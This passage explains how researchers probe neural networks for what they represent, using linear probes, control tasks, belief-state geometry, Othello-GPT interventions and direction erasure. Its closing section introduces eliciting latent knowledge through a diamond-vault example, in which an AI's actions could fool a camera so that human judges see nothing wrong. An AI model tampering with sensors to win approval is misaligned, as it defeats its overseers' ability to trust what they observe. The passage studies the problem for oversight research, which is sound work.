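Because the amount depends on the reader, editing a text can change how much one reader can extract from it without changing how much another can. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They used GPT-5-mini to decide which listings an AI agent would select, and measured how many bits about those decisions a fine-tuned Llama model could extract from the text. After the release of ChatGPT, that number rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. In a study with people,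 the information humans could use changed little or not at all.

Any such figure is an estimate. For simple classes, Xu and colleagues prove that its error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. For a class as large as a language model, Frey and Ethayarajh point out that training is not guaranteed to find the best member, so they have to assume that it does.

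### The lamps under a linear probe

The lamp agent's activations might contain only the two readings, x1 and x2, as separate numbers. A linear probe gives each run a score, s = a·x1 + b·x2 + c, and turns it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that the door is safe. The four scores are

- run 00 (safe): c
- run 01 (unsafe): c + b
- run 10 (unsafe): c + a
- run 11 (safe): c + a + b

The scores in the safe runs and the scores in the unsafe runs each add up to 2c + a + b, so the probe cannot raise its total score for safe doors without raising its total for unsafe doors by the same amount. Because log-loss grows faster the more confidently wrong the probe is, the probe does best by giving every run a score of 0, which means a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without seeing the lamps, so the raw lamps hold 0 bits of usable information about safety for this class.

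A probe can look better by accuracy than by average loss. A probe that predicts "safe" only when both lamps are off is right in three runs out of four. If its scores are 1 in run 00 and −1 in runs 01 and 10, its score in run 11 must be −3. It then gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 in the first three runs and 0.05 in run 11, so its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

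Now suppose the network also computes a third number, z, which is 1 if both lamps were lit and 0 otherwise. A single unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) does this. Safety is then a weighted sum of the activations:

safe = 1 − x1 − x2 + 2z.

A probe with the score 10 × (safe − ½) gives 5 in safe runs and −5 in unsafe ones, so its loss is about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to 0 as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

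| What the activations contain | Mutual information with safety | Usable by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| The second lamp | 0 | 0 |
| Both lamps | 1 | 0 |
| Whether both were lit | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Both lamps, and whether both were lit | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the lamps matched | 1 | 1 |

K and mutual information are the same for an agent that stores each lamp's state in its own memory cell and an agent that has compared the lamps, but usable information for a linear probe differs between them. This difference depends on the probe. A probe with one hidden layer can compute z from the separate lamp states, so for such probes even the raw states carry 1 bit of usable information about z.

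### How strong a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already worried that a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of extracting what the network represents. To measure how much of a score is due to the probe, they introduced *control tasks*. For part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the tag assigned to each word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

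They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real tags, 97.3 per cent, but learned 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The usual way to restrain a probe is dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy.

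Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to read there.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that if the goal is to estimate mutual information, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that needs no training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

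The lamps show another limit of control tasks. There are 16 ways to label the four runs "safe" or "unsafe", and a linear probe on the raw lamps can get 14 of them right. On the other two, "the lamps match" and "the lamps differ", it gets three runs out of four. Its average accuracy on random labels is therefore about 97 per cent, against 75 per cent on the real task, a selectivity of −22 points. Once the network computes z, the probe gets all 16 labellings right, so its selectivity is only 0 even though the network has done the comparison. This happens because even a linear probe can memorise every labelling of four cases. A control task needs many more cases than the probe can memorise.

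*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem in language models. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, the method was the worst probe compared, although a comparison with randomly initialised models had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. That assumption is false because each random tag is a function of the word, which the representation identifies.

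Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), because a probe may simply learn that "walk" is a verb. Some recent controls target one specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a state is. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above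 a random failure) of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes therefore detect something besides position, but the control cannot identify what.

### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the cost of the probe instead of limiting its size. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's vectors, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe and then the corrections to its predictions:

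total length = bits to describe the probe + log-loss of its predictions.

A probe that memorises the labels is accurate but takes many bits to describe. Alice can also send the labels without sending the probe. She sends a few labels, she and the receiver train the same probe on them, she uses it to compress the next batch, and they both retrain on the larger set. This *online code* is short when a probe learns the pattern from few examples.

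On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), so selectivity was negative. With the explicit probe, the description length was, as expected, greater for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163). Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

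Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment, a part-of-speech probe reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7 per cent on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. With the word vectors alone it took 462, so even random layers helped by mixing in the context.

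The method hardly separates agents on a fact as simple as the door's safety, because the probe can compare two lamps nearly as easily as the network can. If the agent stores both lamps, Alice can use a lookup table and send 1 bit the first time each of the four histories appears, for a total of 4 bits over 1,000 doors. If the agent stores only whether the lamps matched, she sends 2 bits. The difference would be enormous for a fact that takes a lot of computation to find, such as a factor of a 600-digit number.

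In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues reply to Pimentel and colleagues by pointing out that a representation that gives each sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors. BERT's vectors are plainly more useful, so they conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal for probing, not that probing is pointless. In their account, choosing V is a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property.

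Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to a baseline. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the information the first extracts from the information the second extracts. The usual practice compares a probe on the representation with a probe on the baseline, which penalises a representation for lacking what the baseline already provides. When the baseline is the raw lamps and the representation is z, a probe on z alone extracts 0.311 bits and a probe on the lamps extracts 0, so the usual comparison credits z with 0.311 bits. A probe on both extracts 1 bit, so conditional probing credits z with 1 bit. The conditional mutual information between z and the target given the lamps is 0, because z is a function of the lamps.

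By the usual comparison, ELMo's first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the word vectors, and its second layer provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. Similarly, in RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information unavailable from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers than researchers had thought.

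Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, acknowledge that Pimentel's earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data. They instead measure what a learner extracts after a given number of examples. Under this measure, processing the input can increase what the learner extracts, and adding input can reduce it. With very little data, a learner given BERT's long vectors did worse than if it had ignored them. As the data grow, the measure approaches mutual information if the learner's class of models contains the true distribution, and usable information otherwise. The two camps now largely agree that the measure should include the reader's limits, but they disagree about which limits to impose.

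### Combinations nobody asked for

A linear probe cannot compare the lamps itself, so if it succeeds, the network must have done part of the comparison. But the network may have done that by accident, which would make the probe a less safe choice than it seems.

The *XOR* of two facts is true when exactly one of them holds, so "the door is unsafe" is the XOR of the two lamps. In January 2024, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, claimed in a discussion that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even without an obvious use for it. Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought this was absurd and tried to refute it. He took true and false statements about which country a city is in, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on the activations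 of Llama-2-13B at the final full stop. A model has no obvious need to know whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" is true, but a linear probe recovered this almost perfectly, as did probes for every other XOR he tried.

This can happen because of the geometry of the activations. The two facts give four cases, and the average activation for each case is a point. If the network adds the same vector for "Alice" whether or not the statement contains "not", the four points form a flat parallelogram, and a linear probe fails on the XOR just as it does on the raw lamps. If "Alice" has even a slightly different effect when "not" is present, the fourth point usually leaves the plane of the other three. The points then form a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can split them into any two groups, including the two that the XOR defines.

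One reader suggested that the difference could arise if some attention heads carry both facts. The two facts would then share each head's limited attention, so the trace each one leaves would depend on whether the other is present. Another reader suggested that early layers compute many combinations before the model has processed enough to determine which ones it needs. Marks leaned towards the view that the model computes many useful features that each correlate a little with the XOR, and that a probe can add them up. Shah thought that some XORs were useful, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true, and that others were by-products that would fade as more facts were combined.

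The evidence does not single out one of these explanations. When Marks shuffled Llama's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but could not detect their XOR beyond the 75 per cent accuracy that a linear threshold on the two facts can reach. So the effect, unlike mutual information, depends on training. A reader who passed made-up features through ten random layers found that the XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, another team found that XOR probes beat 75 per cent only in the last layer at one point in training. A reader working with a company's internal model got over 90 per cent on each fact separately but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, and reported this with low confidence.

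The finding also affects how well a probe generalises. Suppose we train a probe to detect "Alice" only on statements without "not". In those statements, "Alice" and the XOR always agree, so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. On statements with "not", the two directions give opposite answers, and if they are equally strong, the probe does no better than chance. Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. The activations varied much more along the directions for "Alice" and "not" than along the XOR direction, which probably limits how much the XOR harms generalisation.

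High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than it is often taken to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describes it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. A probe for Marks's XOR would probably be selective, since random labels on each statement would be much harder to predict. That would show that the XOR is easy to read from the network's activations, but a useless by-product can be easy to read too.

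Limiting the probe's weights is one way to tell a prominent feature from a faint one. Suppose no weight in the lamp probe may exceed 10. If z ranges from 0 to 1, the probe can extract 0.89 bits about safety. If the same feature ranges only from 0 to 0.01, the probe can extract 0.018 bits, although an unrestricted linear probe would get the full bit in both cases. The limit has to suit the scale of the network's activations, and a feature may be prominent without any later layer using it.

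## What trained agents represent and whether they act on it

A linear probe can detect a feature that no later layer of the network uses. An analyst therefore needs evidence about both what a trained agent's activations represent and what its actions depend on before crediting it with knowledge in a stronger sense than K. Decision theory suggests looking in the activations for the agent's *belief state*, the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that cannot see the full state can act on its belief state alone and do as well as if it used its whole history.

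### Belief states

Let b(s) be the probability that the environment is in state s. After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N.

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, so the sum is the probability of s′ before the new observation. O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

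In the two-lamp system, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each start with probability ¼. When the agent sees that the first lamp is on, 10 and 11 rise to ½ and the others fall to 0. When it sees that the second is on too, 11 rises to 1. If the system has finitely many runs and each has nonzero probability, an agent that keeps its full history knows p, in the sense of K, exactly when its belief state gives p probability 1. The belief state can also give p a probability between 0 and 1, as with the one-in-a-thousand fault, where the probability of safety is 0.999 after the agent sees two lit lamps.

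But like K, the belief state depends only on the history, so whether a trained network computes anything like it has to be tested by experiment.

### Memory in recurrent agents

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) ran an early test with agents in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train recurrent networks to estimate the Q-function. This function gives the future reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action after a given history and then acts as well as possible. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between each network's hidden state and the belief state.

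In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the agent's first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 non-terminal states, so the belief state can carry at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Only one of those bits concerns which way to turn, and the others track the agent's position, which the network needs because the Q-function gives distant rewards less weight.

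Across five designs of recurrent cell, the correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer maze, a maze with random movements, and two tasks in which the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy measure of its altitude.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state's mutual information with beliefs about the relevant variables rose, and its mutual information with beliefs about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent was acting optimally. The history settled as much about the irrelevant variables as before, so an analyst who used the history as the local state would have seen no change in what the agent knew about them.

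These figures are estimates, because nobody can measure mutual information directly in such a system. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish true pairs of hidden state and belief state from mismatched pairs, and its performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. In the maze, even an untrained recurrent network probably puts different histories in different hidden states, at least until the differences become too small for the computer to store. The true mutual information may therefore have been high from the start, and the estimate may have risen because the beliefs became easier to extract. In that case, the curves would be closer to usable information for a flexible reader than to mutual information. The estimates also depend on which histories the current policy produces, but they rose even on histories from a fully random policy, so the changing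 policy cannot fully explain the rise.

More recent work supports the suspicion about untrained memory. Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents a recurrent memory with fixed random weights and trained only the parts around it, in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* In one design, this left 331,778 of 1,119,746 weights to train. The agents recalled observations over hundreds of steps. They matched agents with trained memory on most tasks and did modestly worse on a few. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that agents with frozen memory failed at some counting tasks.

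A single memory cell with a fixed update rule shows how this can work for the lamps. Suppose the cell halves its value at each step and adds the new reading, so that after both lamps it holds ½x1 + x2. That gives 0 in run 00, 1 in run 01, 0.5 in run 10 and 1.5 in run 11. The door is safe at the two extreme values and unsafe at the two middle ones. No linear readout can separate them, but a small trained network can learn to open the door when the value is more than 0.5 away from 0.75. Such a network resembles a flexible probe, but it is part of the agent. This matters for knowledge because it means the agent itself has compared the two readings.

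A capable agent may also not need the full belief state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, the hidden state has to encode only the part of the belief that determines the best action. They identify this part with the *co-state*, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the environment's state shifted slightly. In a standard problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the co-state is the agent's best estimate of the state multiplied by a fixed matrix.

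Training on reward does not reliably lead an agent to represent the optimal co-state. On a stabilisation task where Leeftink and colleagues could compute the optimal co-state, most hidden states contained no more linearly readable information about it than the environment's state did. When they trained the hidden states to match an estimate of the co-state, nearly all contained more. Failing to find a belief state or co-state in a network therefore does not show that the agent acts badly.

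### Belief geometry in transformers

Transformers do not update a running memory, so it is less obvious that they would compute anything like a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token of sequences generated by a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. Because the researchers had built the process, they could compute the exact belief state after any sequence.

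Their first process has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the fitted map sent every sequence to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

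Their second process closely resembles the two lamps. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and then starts again. Suppose an observer knows the process's position in the cycle and has just seen the first bit. That bit doesn't help predict the second, which is random, but it is needed to predict the third. The belief state therefore depends on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, even though the prediction for the next bit is the same in both cases.

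The transformer kept them apart too. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² (share of variation explained) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues found this geometry when they combined the activations of all layers, but not in the final layer alone, where the network can merge belief states that lead to the same prediction.

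Attention constrains how a transformer arrives at belief states, because it gathers information from all earlier tokens in parallel instead of updating a belief one token at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention starts from the prior probabilities and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence. In a one-layer transformer, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the one belief states form. The MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention, then produced the belief-state fractal.

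Adding corrections in this way goes wrong with the lamps. Each state starts at ¼, and each lit lamp adds ¼ to the states that fit it and subtracts ¼ from those that do not. With both lamps lit, state 11 gets ¾, states 01 and 10 get ¼ each, and state 00 gets −¼. These numbers add up to 1, but one is negative. The resulting probability of safety, the sum for states 11 and 00, is ¾ − ¼ = ½, the same as before the agent saw either lamp. A later step therefore has to combine the lamps.

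Most follow-ups have studied language models rather than agents that act for rewards. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave open-source language models sequences from hidden Markov models in the prompt, and found belief states that a linear map could read and that affected the models' predictions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in more realistic text. The best layer of the trained model matched the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and a readout from it identified the true state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. Control models also identified the state more often than chance, because a long stretch in one state makes it easy to guess, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief updating.

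In all these experiments, researchers specify the environment, compute the belief states and look for them in the agent. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes this approach as complementary to inferring an unknown world model from behaviour. Nobody can compute the correct belief state for an agent on the open internet, so researchers cannot make the same comparison there. Many agents built on language models also do not keep a separate belief state. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), they read the whole interaction history, and the model has to infer the state of the environment while it chooses the next action.

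### Othello-GPT

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Othello-GPT is the best-known example. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the moves in order. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent before training. Another network, trained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, had an illegal top prediction only 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorisation does not explain the result.

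Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer of the trained network, hardly better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent on the trained network and about 26 per cent on the random one, so most of their success depended on the network's training.

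Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations step by step until the probe reported a board with one square changed, then had the network predict the next move. The predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, counted an average of 2.72 wrongly included or omitted moves in a baseline that left the activations unchanged, and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method.

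Nanda and colleagues also showed that a linear probe can read the board if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. This probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 75 per cent for black and white. As with the lamps, the difficulty lies in comparing two facts. A disc is black exactly when it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or when neither is true. If the network represents the two facts separately, a linear probe cannot compare them. The earlier probes failed because they were trained to predict black or white, and any negative result from a probe may likewise be due to what it was trained to predict.

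With the linear probe, the intervention became a single addition to the activations. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the direction for "empty" removed one, with an average of 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues later compared the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board with the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read, so the network cannot always be deriving its moves from a complete board. Simpler rules may be enough as the board fills up. The network still responded to edits late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that it computes moves in more than one way.

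The difference between encoding and use is sharper in shallow models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer Othello model. Yet models with few layers do not use the board representation to choose moves, according to a survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervised probes, and found that the models had learned similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. The results are stronger evidence that networks encode the board, but similar features do not show that any of the models acts on them.

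### Erasing a direction

Another test removes the information instead of changing it. If a probe finds a fact along some direction in the activations, the researcher deletes that direction and checks whether the network behaves differently. If v is the direction and a the activations, the edited activations are

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v.

Suppose a lamp network stores x1, x2 and the "both lit" number z, and opens the door only if z is above ½. Since safe = 1 − x1 − x2 + 2z, a perfect linear probe for safe has direction v = (−1, −1, 2), and v·v = 6.

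In run 01, the activations are (0, 1, 0), so a·v is −1, and the edit adds one sixth of v, giving (−1/6, 5/6, 1/3). The table shows all four runs and compares this network with another that stores the same three numbers but opens the door when the probe's readout of safety is above ½.

| Run | Door | Activations before | Activations after | Acts on "both lit": before / after | Acts on safety readout: before / after |
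|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | safe | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | waits / waits | opens / opens |
| 01 | unsafe | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/6, 5/6, 1/3) | waits / waits | waits / opens |
| 10 | unsafe | (1, 0, 0) | (5/6, −1/6, 1/3) | waits / waits | waits / opens |
| 11 | safe | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | opens / opens | opens / opens |

After the edit, z is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, so the network that acts on "both lit" does what it did before. The safety readout is now 1 in every run, so the network that acts on it always opens the door. The same probe works perfectly on both networks, but erasure shows that only one relies on what the probe found.

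But the test's result depends on what the researcher counts as erasing. A new linear probe trained on the edited activations can still extract about 0.04 bits about safety. To leave nothing for any linear probe, the researcher has to make the average activations of the safe and unsafe runs equal. Before any edit, these averages are (½, ½, ½) for safe runs and (½, ½, 0) for unsafe runs, so they differ only in z. Deleting z makes them equal, but the network that acts on "both lit" then never opens the door. The stricter erasure therefore suggests that this network uses safety, while the weaker one suggests that it doesn't. The network actually uses whether both lamps are lit, which is correlated with safety.

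Adding a direction, as Nanda and colleagues did, can also mislead. If we push towards "safe" by adding a third of (−1, −1, 2) to the activations in run 00 or run 01, z rises to 2/3 and the network that acts on "both lit" opens the door. If we push towards "unsafe" by subtracting the same amount in run 11, z falls to 1/3 and the network waits. The direction changes the network's action because it overlaps with z, even though the network never uses the safety readout.

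The same concern applies to belief states in language models. The probability of each next token is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief state, so it is a linear function of the belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* acknowledges that its interventions may therefore work only by changing the part of the belief that determines the next-token probabilities. The Othello interventions are harder to explain this way. An edit to one square has to add and remove the particular moves that the rules imply, and an accidental overlap would be unlikely to do that with so few errors across 1,000 positions.

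### When agents do not act on what they encode

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models that act as agents. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a text grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each of the 3,194 decisions they analysed, the model saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and chose one of four moves. The researchers used probes on the model's activations to estimate its belief about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position.

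They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts. The *belief-action gap* is the loss compared with the best action given the agent's beliefs, and the rest is the further gain from knowing the true state before choosing. In the lamp world, suppose opening a safe door is worth 1, opening an unsafe one −1, and waiting 0. At step 1, an agent with a belief of ½ that waits has a gap of 0, because opening is also worth 0 on average. Its expected loss of ½ comes entirely from not knowing the true state. In the world with the rare fault, an agent that has seen two lit lamps and waits anyway has a gap of 0.998, while knowing the truth would add only 0.001, so nearly all of its loss comes from failing to act on its beliefs.

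In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model's reasoning to 0.268 after it. Sharper beliefs do not explain why the actions improved, because the probes' estimate of the state became less precise over the same period. However, the gap measures disagreement between the chosen move and the inferred values, so some of the fall may simply reflect values that fit the model's moves better. On held-out data, those values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, when guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent.

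Interventions test more directly whether a model acts on what it represents. In experiments by Okcu and colleagues, a readout from the last dozen or so tokens of the reasoning predicted quite well how settled the model's choice was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move at those tokens switched the model to that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal length. Replacing all the activations there with those from another decision redirected its choice in 20.8 per cent. By contrast, appending one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct nearly always changed its preference when it was undecided, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when it was at least 95 per cent committed. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model ignores the information in those activations, since other edits might work. The model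 could also still read the rest of the reasoning text, so it could have recovered what the edit changed.

In three reported cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and moved into it anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies a similar failure in agents that keep a written list of the answers they still consider possible. On one group of tasks, when the base model answered too early, its list usually still contained several answers. But when its list had wrongly narrowed to one answer, it committed to that answer on 71.6 to 99.4 per cent of turns. The agent answers before it has enough evidence in both situations, but it acts on what it has written only in the second, and training it to be more consistent there would not help.

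### Standards for representation and belief

Philosophers have tried to define when a network represents or believes something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. K could never meet the last condition, because an agent cannot know something false. The lamp network that acts on the safety readout meets it, because if a defect holds z at 0 in run 11, the readout falls to −1 and the agent leaves a safe door shut.

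Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a more demanding standard for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They ask whether an internal representation of truth is accurate and coherent (so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true), whether it works uniformly across subjects, and whether the model uses it. Each criterion is a matter of degree. Marks's truth probe would score lower on uniformity because it transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. An agent that writes one thing and does another would score lower on use.

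The table applies these ideas to four agents, each of which keeps the readings of both lamps.

| Agent | Knows whether the door is safe (K) | Linear probe can read safety | Acts on a representation of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the lamps and always waits | yes | no | no |
| Also stores "both lit", and opens when it is on | yes | yes | no |
| Also stores "both lit", and opens on the safety readout | yes | yes | yes |
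| Compares the lamps, stores the result and always waits | yes | yes | no |

Evidence that a network represents something and uses it supports only some claims about what the network can do. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, and that answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a new environment, and one builds a new map while the other keeps its old one. Tests of how well they use the original map could not have revealed this difference.

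Wu separates tracking a state, applying acquired knowledge, learning from a description, learning from examples, and retaining what was learned. On this view, the Othello interventions support the claim that the network tracks the board and uses it to predict moves. They don't show that the network could work out the rules of another game from transcripts of that game.

### Knowledge that changes no action

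If representing a fact requires using it, the last agent in the table fails to represent one that it has worked out.

Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tries defining knowledge by its effect on action. His test is to move an agent suddenly into a different environment and compare its performance with that of an agent that had been there from the start. A go-kart that has planned for a right turn does badly if someone swaps it for a left turn at the last moment. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally badly with or without the swap, so by this test it has no knowledge of the turn. The same is true of a go-kart that drives by bumping into walls while recording everything on a hard drive, so the test avoids the problem that mutual information had with recorded data.

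But Flint also describes a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses it. The map never affects any action, so by this test nobody on board accumulated any knowledge. He finds that conclusion hard to accept, since anyone who had boarded the ship could have seen the map.

One reader objected that the same argument would credit the data recorder with knowledge, because someone could retrieve its hard drive. The reader suggested that the recorder and the map differ in how much computation it would take to use them. Another reader proposed that a region contains knowledge for a particular agent to the extent that the agent could make its behaviour depend on the facts by observing that region. This is close to usable information, with the agent itself as the user. The proposal has trouble with an agent whose goals never require the fact, since we would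 have to change its goals before it used the map.

The lamp agent that compares and then waits needs only a tiny change, since connecting one stored number to the action would make it open the right doors. The agent that stores the two lamps separately needs an extra unit to combine them, and the agent that holds the product of two 300-digit primes needs a way to factor it. If knowing depends on the size of the change, these agents differ in degree, and someone has to decide how large a change an agent can need and still count as knowing.

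## Getting a model to report what it represents

Engineers could connect the waiting agent's stored number to an output that answers questions about the door, instead of to its actions. The hard part is finding the right number, because the numbers stored in a network aren't labelled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, made this a research problem. *Latent knowledge* is what a model represents about the world but may not report.

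### The vault

In their example, an AI system operates the many devices of a vault that holds a diamond, often in ways no human can follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

Some actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. In either case, the predicted video would show nothing wrong. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

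Engineers attach a second output, called the *reporter*, to the predictor's internal computation. They train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will then answer honestly in cases that people do not understand.

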